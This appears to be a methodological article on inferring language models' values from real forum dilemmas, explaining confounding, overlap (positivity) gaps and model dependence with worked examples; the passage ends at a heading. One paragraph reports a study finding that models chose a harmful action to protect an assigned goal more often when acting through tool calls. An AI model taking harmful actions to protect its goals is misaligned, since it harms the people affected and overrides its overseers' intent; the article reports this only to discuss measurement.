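# When values come in fixed bundles in everyday dilemmas: missing combinations and what can still be inferred about language models' values

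## Inferring a model's values from real dilemmas, and what adjustment requires

People get a good deal of personal advice from the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and advice about a marriage, a friendship or a job usually means favouring one value over another. To find out which values a model favours, many researchers give it dilemmas rather than a questionnaire, often using ones that real people have posted on forums such as Reddit, and infer the values from its choices. Real dilemmas are appealing because they are the sort of problems people bring to chatbots, but they have a statistical weakness. Some combinations of values and circumstances are common in forum posts while others are almost absent, and no experimenter has varied one value while holding everything else constant.

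*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tested ten models on the PVQ-40, a questionnaire of short portraits of people, and then on concrete conflicts between values. The models' priorities differed between the two settings, and for a typical value, about eight of the ten models shifted in the same direction.

### From a post to a score

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a simple form of the procedure on 5,728 posts from four Reddit advice forums. An earlier project had already reduced each post to a description, two options, and the costs and benefits of each option. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled the core value behind each option in one to four words. For a user torn between moving to a city and staying in a small town, for example, the labels were *fulfillment* and *stability*. The labelling produced 2,288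 different values, which Chen and colleagues grouped in stages into four broad ones. Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash) then read every dilemma and chose one of the two options without explanation.

The score is a "winning rate". For two values i and j,

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of times the model prefers } i \text{ to } j}{\text{number of dilemmas in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ co-occur}}$$

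A rate above one half means that value i usually beats value j. A value's overall score is the average of its rates against the other three, and "Benevolence & Connection" has the lowest score for all three models.

Two authors reviewed 800 of the labels and accepted 92% of them. When the team reversed the order of the options, about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same. Both figures are decent, but the first comes from a rather lenient test. The reviewers saw GPT-4o's label and its justification and judged whether the label was appropriate, which is an easier test to pass than a comparison with labels people had written independently.

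People can also do the first part of the labelling. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) studied "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where writers describe something they did and commenters vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Human coders sorted 5,090 posts by type of dilemma, and a machine-learning system extended their codes to 369,161 posts. The study concerned human verdicts, but the same kind of post can be used with models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) prompts models for one of five verdicts, including "everyone is at fault" and "not enough information", whereas Chen and colleagues offered two.

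*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) found that, in the same conflict, the model chose the harmful action more often when it answered with a tool call (a command that carries out the action) than when it only stated a choice. A winning rate measured under one way of asking may therefore not hold under another.

### Why one choice is ambiguous

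In a hypothetical post, a close friend is having an affair and asks you to hide it from their spouse. You can tell the spouse or keep the secret. The model under study chooses to tell the spouse.

A scheme with one value per option would probably classify this dilemma as honesty against loyalty and count telling as a choice for honesty. But silence also hurts the spouse, so a model that gave honesty little weight might still tell for the spouse's sake. Another might tell because it gives loyalty to a friend almost no weight. The choice to tell is consistent with all of these explanations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge more generally that one option may carry several values at once.

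Listing every value attached to an action shows the ambiguity but doesn't resolve it. *DailyDilemmas* (2024), a collection of everyday dilemmas with two possible actions each, attaches a set of values to each action and compares the values a model selects with those it neglects. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gives an example from that collection, in which Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is linked to honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and silence to self, independence and privacy. A model that chooses disclosure is counted as selecting all six of its values, but we can't tell from the choice which of them influenced the decision.

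Better labels would not help much, because a value can strongly support an action and still have nothing to do with why the model chose that action. For *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), human raters scored how strongly each machine-written value supported its action. The average was 4.25 out of 5, which is good evidence that the values fit the actions.

### Confounding, and what the comparison should measure

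To infer a model's values, we can compare its choices across many posts. Let A stand for the value contrast, with A = 1 when loyalty stands against honesty and A = 0 when convenience does (for example, when telling the truth would give the writer an awkward afternoon). Let Y = 1 when the model picks the honest option. If the model picks the honest option less often in the loyalty posts than in the convenience posts, it seems to give loyalty more weight than convenience.

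The affair shows how that inference can go wrong. Secrets that people keep for friends hurt somebody more often than small lies of convenience do, and harm is itself a reason to tell. The raw difference between the two groups therefore combines the effect of loyalty with the opposing effect of harm, and the two might even cancel. This is called confounding, which occurs when another feature differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. Recorded features of this kind, such as harm to a third party or the closeness of the people involved, are covariates, and X stands for all of them together.

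Yudkin and colleagues faced the problem with human judges. Commenters condemned cheating more often than intentional harm (45.3% against 39.2% on the study's measure), but the researchers do not conclude that people mind dishonesty more than harm. People post when they are unsure whether they did wrong, so the worst cases of harm probably never reach the forum, and the study did not control for severity.

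To say what the comparison ought to measure, statisticians speak of potential outcomes. Each dilemma has two: Y¹, the choice the model would make if the post set loyalty against honesty, and Y⁰, the choice it would make if the post set convenience against honesty and were otherwise the same. The forum supplies one version of each post, so one of the two is always missing. (An experimenter could write the other version. An analyst who takes the posts as they stand has to infer it.)

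The estimand is the exact quantity we want to estimate. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the answer to "what is the question?" Here it could be E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰], the average difference over all the dilemmas in the forum where honesty is at stake. The definition includes the population, so an average over only those dilemmas in which a third party gets hurt is a different estimand and may well have a different value.

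### Standardisation and its two conditions

Standardisation deals with confounding by comparing like with like. The analyst splits the posts by level of X, finds the rate of honest choices on each side of the contrast within each level, and then averages over the levels, giving each level its share of all posts as its weight:

$$\sum_x E[Y \mid A = a, X = x]\; P(X = x)$$

The difference between this sum at a = 1 and at a = 0 is the adjusted estimate.

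Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example with 20 patients. Of the 13 who received a heart transplant, 7 died; of the 7 who did not, 3 died. The raw risk ratio is 1.26, so transplants look harmful. But 69% of the transplanted patients were in critical condition, against 43% of the others. Among the 8 patients in non-critical condition, the risk of death was 1/4 with or without a transplant, and among the 12 in critical condition it was 2/3 with or without one. The standardised risk is therefore 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.5 with or without a transplant, a ratio of 1. Transplants looked harmful only because the patients who received them were more often in critical condition.

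Why may an analyst treat this weighted average as the average of a potential outcome? The argument takes three steps:

$$E[Y^a] = \sum_x E[Y^a \mid X = x]P(X = x) = \sum_x E[Y^a \mid A = a, X = x]P(X = x) = \sum_x E[Y \mid A = a, X = x]P(X = x)$$

The first step holds because an overall average is the weighted average of its parts. The last step holds if the label A = a has a definite meaning, so that a post with that label shows the corresponding potential outcome. This is already doubtful if "loyalty" covers a promise to a sister in one post and a non-disclosure agreement in another. The argument depends mostly on the middle step, which needs two conditions.

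One requirement is that the analyst has recorded all the relevant differences. Within a level of X, the loyalty posts and the convenience posts must be alike in everything else that affects the choice, so that either group can stand in for the other. This is usually called exchangeability.

The other is overlap, or positivity:

$$0 < P(A = 1 \mid X = x) < 1 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that occurs}$$

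The probability in the middle is the propensity score, the chance that a dilemma with covariates x shows the loyalty side of the contrast. Overlap means that this chance is strictly between 0 and 1, so both sides can occur at every level of x. This must hold only for levels that occur in the population of interest, and only for covariates that the adjustment needs. For example, if the day of the week does not affect the model's choice, it does not matter if no loyalty post appeared on a Tuesday.

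The sum cannot be computed without overlap. Suppose the doctors had given a heart to every patient in critical condition. The standardised risk without a transplant would then be 0.4 × 1/4 plus 0.6 times the risk among untreated critical patients, which is undefined because there are no such patients. The same happens with dilemmas if every loyalty post involves harm to someone. The average choice for "loyalty against honesty, nobody hurt" is undefined, yet the formula still gives it the full weight of all the harmless posts. Weighting methods also fail, because they divide by the propensity score, which is zero here.

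### Gaps in the source and gaps in the sample

Each combination of values and covariates is a cell, and a cell may be empty for two reasons. In a structural violation, the combination cannot occur in the source. If X records how close the people are, posts about complete strangers will never set loyalty against honesty, because there is no bond to be loyal to, and collecting more posts would not fill the cell. In a chance violation, the combination could occur but happens to be missing or rare in this sample. *Causal Inference* gives an example from a study of 1,566 smokers. None of the four white women aged 66 quit, but some of those aged 65 and 69 did, so the lack of quitters at 66 doesn't mean that quitting is impossible at that age.

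Analysts often cannot tell a structural gap from a chance one using counts alone. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) gives a table of 246 people in which one group contains 15 who took the action under study and none who did not. This is consistent with a population in which such people cannot go without the action, but also with one in which 1% of them do. In the second population, all members of a group of 15 would have taken the action about 86% of the time. Analysts have to use background knowledge to decide which kind of gap they have, and the remedy depends on the answer. Chatton and colleagues hold that no statistical procedure can repair a structural gap, so the analyst must change the question. More data may fill a chance gap, as may a model that estimates the empty cell from neighbouring cells, though using the model requires an assumption.

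The secret that hurts nobody falls somewhere between the two kinds of gap. Nothing forbids a post about it, but people usually post on a forum about things that trouble them, and few are troubled by doing a friend a harmless favour. In a similar case, Zivich and colleagues are still willing to call a gap structural even though the probability is above zero, because patients with a penicillin allergy sometimes receive penicillin by mistake. Their version of the condition therefore requires a probability above some small positive threshold.

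(The names for all this vary, and "practical" is a trap. Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021), in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, contrast "fundamental" gaps with "practical" ones that come from small samples, and *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) also keeps the word for combinations that are possible but scarce. Chatton and colleagues at one point attach it to structural gaps.)

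### Two problems that resemble a lack of overlap

Unmeasured confounding is a failure of the first condition. If the writers of loyalty posts tend to describe the deceived person more warmly, and warmth sways the model but nobody recorded it, the standardised figure will be wrong even if every cell is full. Counting cannot reveal this error, because testing for it would require the choices the model would have made on versions of the posts that nobody wrote. A lack of overlap concerns differences that the analyst did record, so counting often helps there. Each further covariate makes the first condition more believable but splits the cells again, which makes overlap harder to achieve. In the smoking study, nine covariates in coarse categories would already give over two million combinations for 1,566 people.

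Ordinary correlation between predictors is a milder problem than an empty cell. For example, a set of 1,000 posts might include 450 that involve both loyalty and harm, 450 that involve neither, 50 that involve only loyalty, and 50 that involve only harm. Loyalty and harm then have a high correlation of 0.8, but every comparison still has posts on both sides. The correlation makes the estimate less precise, and more posts will improve it. An empty cell can occur even when correlations are modest. In the table of Zivich and colleagues, the action correlates with the two covariates at only about −0.37 and −0.11, so an analyst who screened the predictors for high correlations would miss the empty cell.

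## Which values occur together in forum dilemmas

To compare loyalty with convenience, an analyst needs to know how many posts set honesty against each of them, both when somebody gets hurt and when nobody does. Most large studies of forum dilemmas count how often single values or types of dilemma appear, and some count pairs, but the counts seldom include circumstances such as harm. They still show roughly which combinations are likely to be missing.

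Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, analysed threads from "Am I the Asshole?" and found that most combine at least two topics, such as family and money. They also found interaction effects, so the moral concerns in a story had no simple relationship to the commenters' verdict. Topics don't identify the values at stake, since a quarrel about family and money might be about fairness, gratitude or a broken promise. But the finding explains much of the appeal of forum posts to researchers, as *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) lists "overlapping concerns" among the things that controlled designs miss.

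### Common types and rare ones

Yudkin and colleagues identified 29 types of dilemma. Each describes something that a person, usually the writer, may have done wrong, such as hiding information or being rude. The people who coded the first 5,090 posts chose an average of 2.76 types per post.

Some types are much more common than others. "Relational transgression", which means doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of, appears in 44.2% of the 369,161 posts, and overreacting to someone's behaviour in 35.7%. Broken promises appear in 9.0%, privacy violations in 2.3%, and the rarest type in 1.2%.

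If types occurred independently of one another, two types with a frequency of 1.2% each would appear together in about 53 of the 369,161 posts (0.012 × 0.012 × 369,161). In a set of 5,728 posts, the size Chen and colleagues used, we would expect them together less than once. So a combination of two rare types can easily be missing from a sample of ordinary size, even if nothing about the types prevents them from occurring together.

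However, the prevalence of each type depends on circumstances, of which Yudkin and colleagues studied closeness most carefully. They searched the posts for 41 relationships ("my sister", "my neighbor"), asked 100 people to rate how close each relationship usually is, and estimated how the prevalence of each type changes with closeness. The standardised coefficients are 0.23 for failing to do what someone in a relationship expects, 0.21 for relational transgressions, −0.15 for breaking a public norm and −0.18 for reporting someone to an authority. A coefficient of 0.23 means that when closeness rises by one standard deviation, prevalence rises by 0.23 standard deviations. That is a modest association, and closeness alone will probably leave few cells completely empty. But the measure is crude, because every mother gets the same closeness score whether the writer phones her daily or hasn't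 spoken to her in ten years. The true association may well be stronger.

The coefficient for reporting is the most relevant to honesty and loyalty, because reporting someone is one of the few types of dilemma in which the two can openly conflict. Reporting is less common between people who are close, where loyalty would usually be strongest.

### What the coding scheme builds in

Some bundles come from the definitions that coders use. Seven of the 29 types concern honesty, and the most general one for telling the truth is "revelation", which appears in 14.3% of posts. Yudkin and colleagues define it as "causing harm, offense, or other negative emotions by telling the truth". A truthful remark that upsets nobody cannot count as revelation under this definition, so the cell for revelation without harm is empty before anyone reads a post. (Two narrower types, reporting to an authority and divulging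 a secret, have no harm in their definitions.)

Under that definition, somebody in a revelation post suffers from hearing the truth, which is a reason to keep quiet, whereas the spouse in the affair example suffers from the silence, which is a reason to tell. An analyst who adjusted for a single "somebody gets hurt" covariate would treat these posts as alike, even though the harm favors silence in one and telling in the other. The analyst needs at least two covariates, one for harm from telling and one for harm from silence, and the extra covariate divides the posts into still smaller cells.

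The types also depend on what the writer did. If you keep your friend's affair secret and then ask whether you were wrong, your post is about concealment. If you tell the spouse, it is about a secret violation and probably revelation as well, even though the dilemma was the same. Yudkin and colleagues grouped their types by meaning rather than by statistical clustering because revealing and concealing information may rarely or never occur together as judgments of one scenario. A table of their types would therefore have an almost empty cell for revelation with concealment, although people often have to choose between the two.

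Loyalty has no type of its own in this scheme. The nearest theme is "relational obligation", which Yudkin and colleagues deliberately keep separate from loyalty. In one of their examples, the writer took other people's clothes out of the washing machine and did not hang them up. The writer may have neglected a duty to the household, but it would be odd to call that disloyalty. Yudkin and colleagues also scored the posts with a dictionary of words associated with moral concerns, including loyalty. The prevalence of secret violations correlated below 0.1 with every concern in the dictionary. Revealing a friend's secret is clearly disloyal, so an analyst who relied on such a dictionary to find posts about loyalty would probably miss many of them.

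### The same option or opposite options

Two values can appear in one post because they support the same option or because they support different ones, and counting how often they appear together doesn't distinguish these cases. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), a project that lists the values, rights and duties relevant to a situation, found both patterns among values that often appear together. Deterrence and rehabilitation, for example, tend to represent opposing views. Child well-being often appears with discipline simply because the input included situations such as spanking children.

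A model's choice is evidence of how it weighs honesty against loyalty only if the two values support opposite options. For every pair of values, an analyst therefore needs to count how often they support the same option and how often they support opposite ones.

*Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas* (Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing both. The project produced the structured posts that Chen and colleagues later used. Bhatia and colleagues collected over 100,000 dilemmas, mainly from Reddit's r/Advice forum, with some from a survey of US adults. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, picked out the posts with exactly two options and listed the costs and benefits of each. A second program compared the meaning of every cost and benefit with sentences that represent 207 attributes, such as "increases wealth" for money. The attributes come from earlier research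 in psychology and related fields. Of these, 135 are personal goals, while only ten belong to the standard list of human values and five to a standard list of moral concerns.

Attributes that occur together within single options form clusters such as physical health, money and finance, and risk and stability. Social attributes divide into several clusters, and "being loyal" belongs to one for personal virtues. This suggests that an option that supports loyalty often supports other virtues too. If honesty is often one of them, the same option supports both values in many posts, and those posts can't be used to compare the two.

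In r/Advice dilemmas, the most common conflict between opposing options is between money or work and personal relationships, as when someone is deciding whether to take a job that would mean moving away from their partner. Family closeness also conflicts with personal growth, and safety conflicts with both money and romance. None of the trade-offs Bhatia and colleagues single out is between two moral principles, such as honesty and loyalty.

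Posts that mention only one person are more likely to be about work, money and personal development, while posts that mention two people are more likely to be about romance, friendship and family. Posts with older people involve more professional concerns, and posts with pairs of young people involve more concerns about sex, romance and mental health. If an analyst compared career values with relationship values in these data, the two groups of posts would also differ in the number and ages of the people involved.

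The attribute scores measure how similar sentences are in meaning, so every option has some score on every attribute, and whether a cell is "empty" depends on the cut-off the analyst picks. Attributes with similar wording will also get similar scores, so part of the clustering may reflect the English language more than the dilemmas.

*DailyDilemmas* records a set of values for each action, so it can also show which values occur on the same side of a dilemma. GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas, but the values are still unevenly spread. Among those that correspond to Aristotle's virtues, truthfulness accounts for more than half, courage for 22% and patience for 12%. *DailyDilemmas* started with over 50,000 generated dilemmas and dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, which left 301 values. The final 1,360 dilemmas are a sample of 80 from each of 17 topics. To make scores comparable,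 the paper divides them by the number of values on the same dimension. This corrects for how often a value appears but not for which other values appear beside it.

### How many pairs must be empty

Chen and colleagues gave each option a single value, so each dilemma provides exactly one pair. They grouped their 2,288 values into 175 clusters, then 33, then 4. The 175 clusters form 175 × 174 / 2 = 15,225 possible pairs. Even if each of the 5,728 dilemmas showed a different pair, 9,497 pairs (62%) would not appear in any dilemma.

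| Number of values | Possible pairs | Dilemmas per pair, on average | Pairs that must be empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,288 | 2,616,328 | 0.002 | at least 99.8% |
| 175 | 15,225 | 0.4 | at least 62% |
| 33 | 528 | 10.8 | none by arithmetic alone |
| 4 | 6 | 955 | none by arithmetic alone |

The true shares are certainly higher, because the dilemmas are not spread evenly. Chen and colleagues list the five most frequent pairs at the 33-value level for each of their four forums. Eighteen of these twenty entries include security or stability, and none includes honesty. An analyst can ignore many of the empty pairs because they are of no interest. But the table also leaves out the circumstances of the dilemmas. Splitting the 528 pairs by whether a third party gets hurt and by three levels of closeness gives 3,168 cells, with fewer than two dilemmas per cell on average.

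Grouping the values into broader categories gives every pair plenty of dilemmas, but it can put the two opposing values of a dilemma in the same category. Chen and colleagues trace one value through the levels: "Perseverance in Love" becomes "Loyalty in Relationship", then "Commitment", and finally "Benevolence & Connection", which also covers care for others. Suppose a labeller described the affair as care for the spouse against loyalty to the friend. At the top level both sides would be "Benevolence & Connection", and the dilemma would drop out of the analysis because the winning rate compares only different values. The top-level results can therefore answer only part of the question about loyalty.

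The single label also hides any other value behind an option, because GPT-4o had to name only the most dominant one. If telling the spouse serves both honesty and care but is labeled as honesty, the data can't distinguish it from an option that serves honesty alone. The networks that Chen and colleagues draw therefore show which values oppose each other, but not which values support the same option.

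### What the winning rates may be picking up

The winning rate is a raw proportion, and a value's overall score weights its three rivals equally. Equal weighting keeps a value from scoring high merely because most of its dilemmas are against a weak rival, but it doesn't adjust for anything else about the dilemmas.

All three models scored "Exploration & Growth" above "Benevolence & Connection". The gap was 0.125 for GPT-4o, 0.159 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.199 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. It was in the same direction in every forum, although DeepSeek's was not statistically significant in the men's forum. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models favour self-development over care for relationships, and worry that advice from such models may push many people the same way.

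That may be right, but the bundling of values could also explain the result. People who are happy with a partner rarely ask strangers whether they should leave. In the posts that set commitment against security, the other person has probably often behaved badly, and a model might choose security for that reason, not because it gives commitment little weight. A sensible human adviser who valued commitment highly could make the same choices. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need posts in which someone considers leaving a kind and reliable partner for security, and such posts must be uncommon.

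The results vary by forum, so circumstances do make a difference. For GPT-4o, the gap between growth and benevolence was 0.069 in the women's forum and 0.337 in the friendship forum. The other two models also had a much larger gap in the friendship forum. Some of this could be noise, as the friendship forum contributed only 484 posts. For all three models, though, "Security & Stability" had a significantly higher winning rate in the women's forum than in the career forum, while growth had a lower one. The women's forum supplied 3,095 of the 5,728 posts and the career forum 1,760, so the pooled scores depend heavily on what people post in those two forums, and the same models would score differently with another mix.

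### Sharp conflicts are scarce

For an experiment on AI advisers, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, needed dilemmas in which each option clearly served a different value, but they found few. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, in which neighbouring values are broadly compatible and others, such as achievement and benevolence, are opposed.

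The study started with 200 everyday dilemmas from MoReBench, a moral reasoning benchmark that drew them from *DailyDilemmas*. Experts had described the tension in each one. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then independently matched the two sides of each tension to Schwartz's values. GPT-5.5 placed the two sides at opposite poles of an axis in 57 dilemmas, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 49. The models agreed on the axis for 39 dilemmas, and for 37 of those they also named the same pair of values. In 25, both rated the match as high. Of these, 18 also passed a check that the situation was an everyday one on which reasonable people could disagree. After further checks, eight were left for the experiment.

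Most of the other dilemmas set neighbouring values against each other. The most common combination was benevolence against security (42 dilemmas), as when care for one person conflicts with a family's stability. Benevolence against self-direction and benevolence against universalism (fairness and concern for everyone) each appeared in 22 dilemmas.

The drop from 200 to 18 overstates the scarcity a little, since each filter also removes dilemmas on which the two models disagreed or were unsure. But even by the more generous single-model counts, only about a quarter of the dilemmas have sharply opposed values. GPT-4 wrote these dilemmas to resemble everyday life. The proportion among real Reddit posts could be different, but nothing about the dilemmas suggests that clean conflicts would be easier to find there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a study of opposed values covers "one slice"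 of everyday dilemmas.

### Why values come in bundles

The most important cause of these bundles is probably how people choose which dilemmas to post. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, the moderators of "Am I the Asshole?" describe it as a place to find out whether you were wrong in "an argument that's been bothering you". Arguments bother people when there are serious reasons on both sides, and selecting for such arguments can make features occur together in the posts even if they are unrelated in life.

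For example, suppose honesty is at stake in 10,000 situations. Loyalty is a reason to keep quiet in half of them and, independently, silence would hurt somebody in half of them, so each of the four combinations has 2,500 situations. People post 10% of the situations with both loyalty and harm, because those are agonising, and 1% of the rest. The forum then receives 250 posts with both features and 25 with each of the other three combinations. Harm is present in 91% of the 275 posts with loyalty, but in only half of the 50 posts without it. Loyalty and harm were unrelated in the 10,000 situations, but they are strongly related on the forum, where only 25 posts involve loyalty without harm.

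The same selection removes extreme cases, as Yudkin and colleagues recognised when they compared honesty with harm. A study of a model's choices on these posts therefore could not show how the model weighs honesty when the truth would cause grave harm.

Surveys have the same problem when researchers ask participants for difficult cases, as they did in the two surveys that follow. Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 Americans, selected to match the population, to describe an experience that made them worry that they had been in the wrong. The frequencies of the 29 types in this survey correlated at 0.73 with those on Reddit. Bhatia and colleagues did something similar for r/Advice and found a correlation of 0.90 between the frequencies of their attributes. These correlations are good reasons to believe that Reddit's dilemmas are not peculiar to Reddit. But single types or attributes can be similarly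 frequent in two sources and still occur in quite different combinations.

Moderators and researchers then filter what people post. A forum rule against descriptions of violence would remove posts about severe harm, along with whatever values were at stake in them. Yudkin and colleagues began with 509,230 posts and kept only those with at least five comments, which, after some further cleaning, left 369,161. Low engagement may be a sign of low quality, as they argue, but a post about a harmless favour for a friend might also attract few comments. Bhatia and colleagues removed posts that were too long or too short or did not offer exactly two options. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, wanted to prevent language models from recognising posts from their training data. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 22,451 posts and kept only the 1,618 (7.2%) that never looked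 like "Am I the Asshole?" material in three checks. This precaution is reasonable, but the surviving posts may well differ from the rest in their combinations of values.

Some values also imply other values or certain circumstances. Loyalty, for example, implies a bond. A promise creates an obligation between two people, which is why Yudkin and colleagues put broken promises under relational obligation rather than honesty. Such connections leave structural gaps in the combinations of values that occur.

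Lastly, coders may work from overlapping definitions. In the list that Park and colleagues gave their two models, benevolence is "care for and loyalty to close others". A coder with this list can't record loyalty without care, or a conflict between the two. The list also omits honesty, so a coder must record an honest act under some other value, such as conformity or universalism, and two coders could easily choose differently. Gaps of this kind are the easiest to fix, because the posts may already exist and only need new labels.

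### Honesty against loyalty when nobody gets hurt

None of these articles has a table counting dilemmas that set honesty against loyalty and involve no harm to anyone. Yudkin and colleagues report frequencies for single types, and the cluster analysis in their supplement groups types with similar patterns but does not count combinations. Chen and colleagues count pairs of values but do not record harm separately. Russo and colleagues count 60 values one at a time in the reasons that commenters and models gave for their verdicts. Honesty makes up 3.5% of the values that human commenters mentioned, while loyalty is not among the ten most frequent values for either humans or models.

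The secret that hurts nobody therefore illustrates a combination that is probably rare, given how people choose what to post and how rarely two moral principles oppose each other in the published trade-offs. But nobody has documented that it is rare, let alone absent, and a large collection might contain some examples. A combination that occurs in one post in ten thousand would appear about 37 times in the 369,161 posts of Yudkin and colleagues. Their data and those of Chen and colleagues are public, so anyone could check by labeling the posts for loyalty and for both kinds of harm.

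## What a missing combination leaves undetermined

Suppose a collection of 10,000 posts contains a few dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with loyalty and nobody gets hurt. The numbers in this table are invented. The percentages show how often the model picks the honest option, and "hurt" means that a third party suffers if the truth stays hidden.

| | Nobody gets hurt | A third party gets hurt |
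|---|---|---|
| Honesty against convenience | 4,000 posts, 80% | 2,000 posts, 90% |
| Honesty against loyalty | 20 posts, rate treated as unknown | 3,980 posts, 70% |

The model picks the honest option in 83% of all convenience posts and about 70% of loyalty posts, a gap of 13 points. Among posts with harm, the gap is 20 points. Harm is a confounder, so the raw comparison understates the effect of loyalty. Standardisation would correct this, but it requires the rate in the cell with 20 posts. That rate would get a weight of 40.2%, the share of all posts in which nobody gets hurt.

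A rate estimated from the 20 loyalty posts labelled as not involving harm has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Those labels may also be wrong. If all 4,000 loyalty posts involved harm and the labeller missed it in one post out of 200, the table would look the same. An error rate of 0.5% would be very good for a language model that labels values and circumstances.

### Three models and three answers

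An analyst would usually estimate the missing combination with a regression that assumes loyalty has the same effect with or without harm. But whether the effect is the same depends on the scale the analyst chooses.

On the probability scale, loyalty lowers the rate by 20 points, from 90% to 70%, when somebody gets hurt. Subtracting the same 20 points from 80% gives 60%.

Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, works with log-odds instead. The odds are the probability of the honest choice divided by the probability of the other choice, so 80%, 90% and 70% become 4, 9 and 7/3. Adding on the log-odds scale is the same as multiplying the odds:

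$$4 \times \frac{7/3}{9} = \frac{28}{27}, \qquad \frac{28}{28+27} = 0.51$$

A multiplicative model assumes that loyalty changes the rate by a constant ratio. The ratio is 70/90, and 80% × 70/90 = 62%.

A reasonable-looking model can also predict a value outside the range of these three answers. The multiplicative model could be applied to dishonest choices instead of honest ones. When somebody gets hurt, loyalty triples the share of dishonest choices from 10% to 30%. Tripling the 20% in the harmless convenience posts gives 60%, which leaves 40% for honesty. The same rule therefore predicts 62% or 40% honesty, depending on whether the analyst applies it to honest or dishonest choices.

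### Why a good fit doesn't settle the question

All of these models reproduce the three full cells exactly. To see why the posts can't decide between them, let A = 1 for loyalty and H = 1 for harm, and write

$$g(p) = \alpha + \beta A + \gamma H + \delta AH$$

where g is the chosen scale and δ is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of loyalty changes when harm is present. Each of the models above sets δ to zero on its own scale. The proof that δ could be something else takes two lines:

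1. In the three full cells, A = 1 only where H = 1, so AH = A and the model reduces to α + (β + δ)A + γH.
2. For any number t, replacing β with β − t and δ with δ + t therefore leaves every fitted value unchanged, while the prediction for the missing cell moves from α + β to α + β − t.

The posts determine the sum β + δ but not β or δ individually. On the log-odds scale, t can be any number, while on the probability scale the only limit is that the missing rate must lie between 0% and 100%.

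How the sum divides between β and δ matters because each division corresponds to a different way of weighing the values. On the probability scale the sum is −0.2, and at least two ways of dividing it seem plausible. Loyalty might sway a model more when silence hurts nobody, so that β is −0.4, δ is +0.2 and the missing rate is 40%. Or the model might treat a harmless secret as too trivial for loyalty to matter, so that β is 0, δ is −0.2 and the missing rate is 80%.

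Cross-validation can't distinguish between the models. It fits each one to some of the posts and scores its predictions on the rest, but the rest come from the same three cells, where the models make the same predictions. Collecting more posts wouldn't help either if the same combination were still missing.

The problem also arises when a covariate varies continuously. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, discuss trials that admit only HIV patients whose count of a type of immune cell is above or below some threshold. Even if researchers knew exactly how the treatment effect varies with the count among admitted patients, many different curves could extend that relationship past the threshold. The risk of extrapolating wrongly is greatest when the size of the effect depends on the covariate,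 and we don't know whether the effects of loyalty and harm depend on each other.

### Why regression output looks precise

If the 20 posts are left out and the analyst includes the interaction, the columns of data for A and AH are identical. Most software then drops one of them or prints a warning. An analyst who never includes the interaction sees no warning. The additive model reports a loyalty coefficient of −0.20 with a standard error of

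$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{3{,}980} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.01$$

The loyalty coefficient is a precise estimate of the effect of loyalty among posts with harm, but it is easily mistaken for the effect of loyalty in general. Its standard error measures how much the coefficient would vary from sample to sample if the form of the model were right, so it doesn't include any uncertainty about the form itself.

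| Model | Missing rate | 95% interval | Average effect of loyalty over all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive in probability | 60% | 58% to 62% | −20.0 points |
| Additive in log-odds | 51% | 46% to 55% | −23.7 points |
| Multiplicative | 62% | 60% to 64% | −19.1 points |

The first two intervals don't overlap, although both models fit perfectly. Ten times as many posts in every full cell would make each interval about a third as wide but leave the three centres where they are. The analyst would be more confident of an answer that still depended on the choice of scale.

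### Flexible learners copy a neighbour

Machine-learning methods also face this problem, even though they don't require the analyst to pick a scale for the effects. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, explain that in ordinary regression every data point can influence the whole line, whereas tree-based and other adaptive methods rely mostly on nearby points. An empty cell has no nearby points, so these methods have to borrow from a neighbouring cell.

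A decision tree, for example, repeatedly splits the posts by whichever feature best separates their outcomes. In the three full cells, it would split by loyalty first, because the rates for loyalty and convenience posts (70% and 83%) differ more than the rates for posts with and without harm (77% and 80%). Every loyalty post in these cells involves harm, so the tree can't split that group by harm and predicts 70% for a harmless loyalty post. A tree that split by harm first would group the same post with the harmless convenience posts and predict 80%. A random forest, which averages many trees grown with some randomness, would usually predict a rate between the two.

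These predictions are all higher than those of the three regression models. The first tree relies on the implicit assumption that harm makes no difference once loyalty is at stake, and the second on the assumption that loyalty makes no difference when nobody gets hurt. An analyst would probably hesitate to state either assumption explicitly.

A model that includes the interaction also produces a prediction when fitted with a penalty on large coefficients. A light ridge penalty, which favours several small coefficients over one large one, divides the loyalty effect equally between β and δ. A logistic model fitted this way predicts 67%. This number follows from the penalty, and a different penalty could change it.

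### Model dependence

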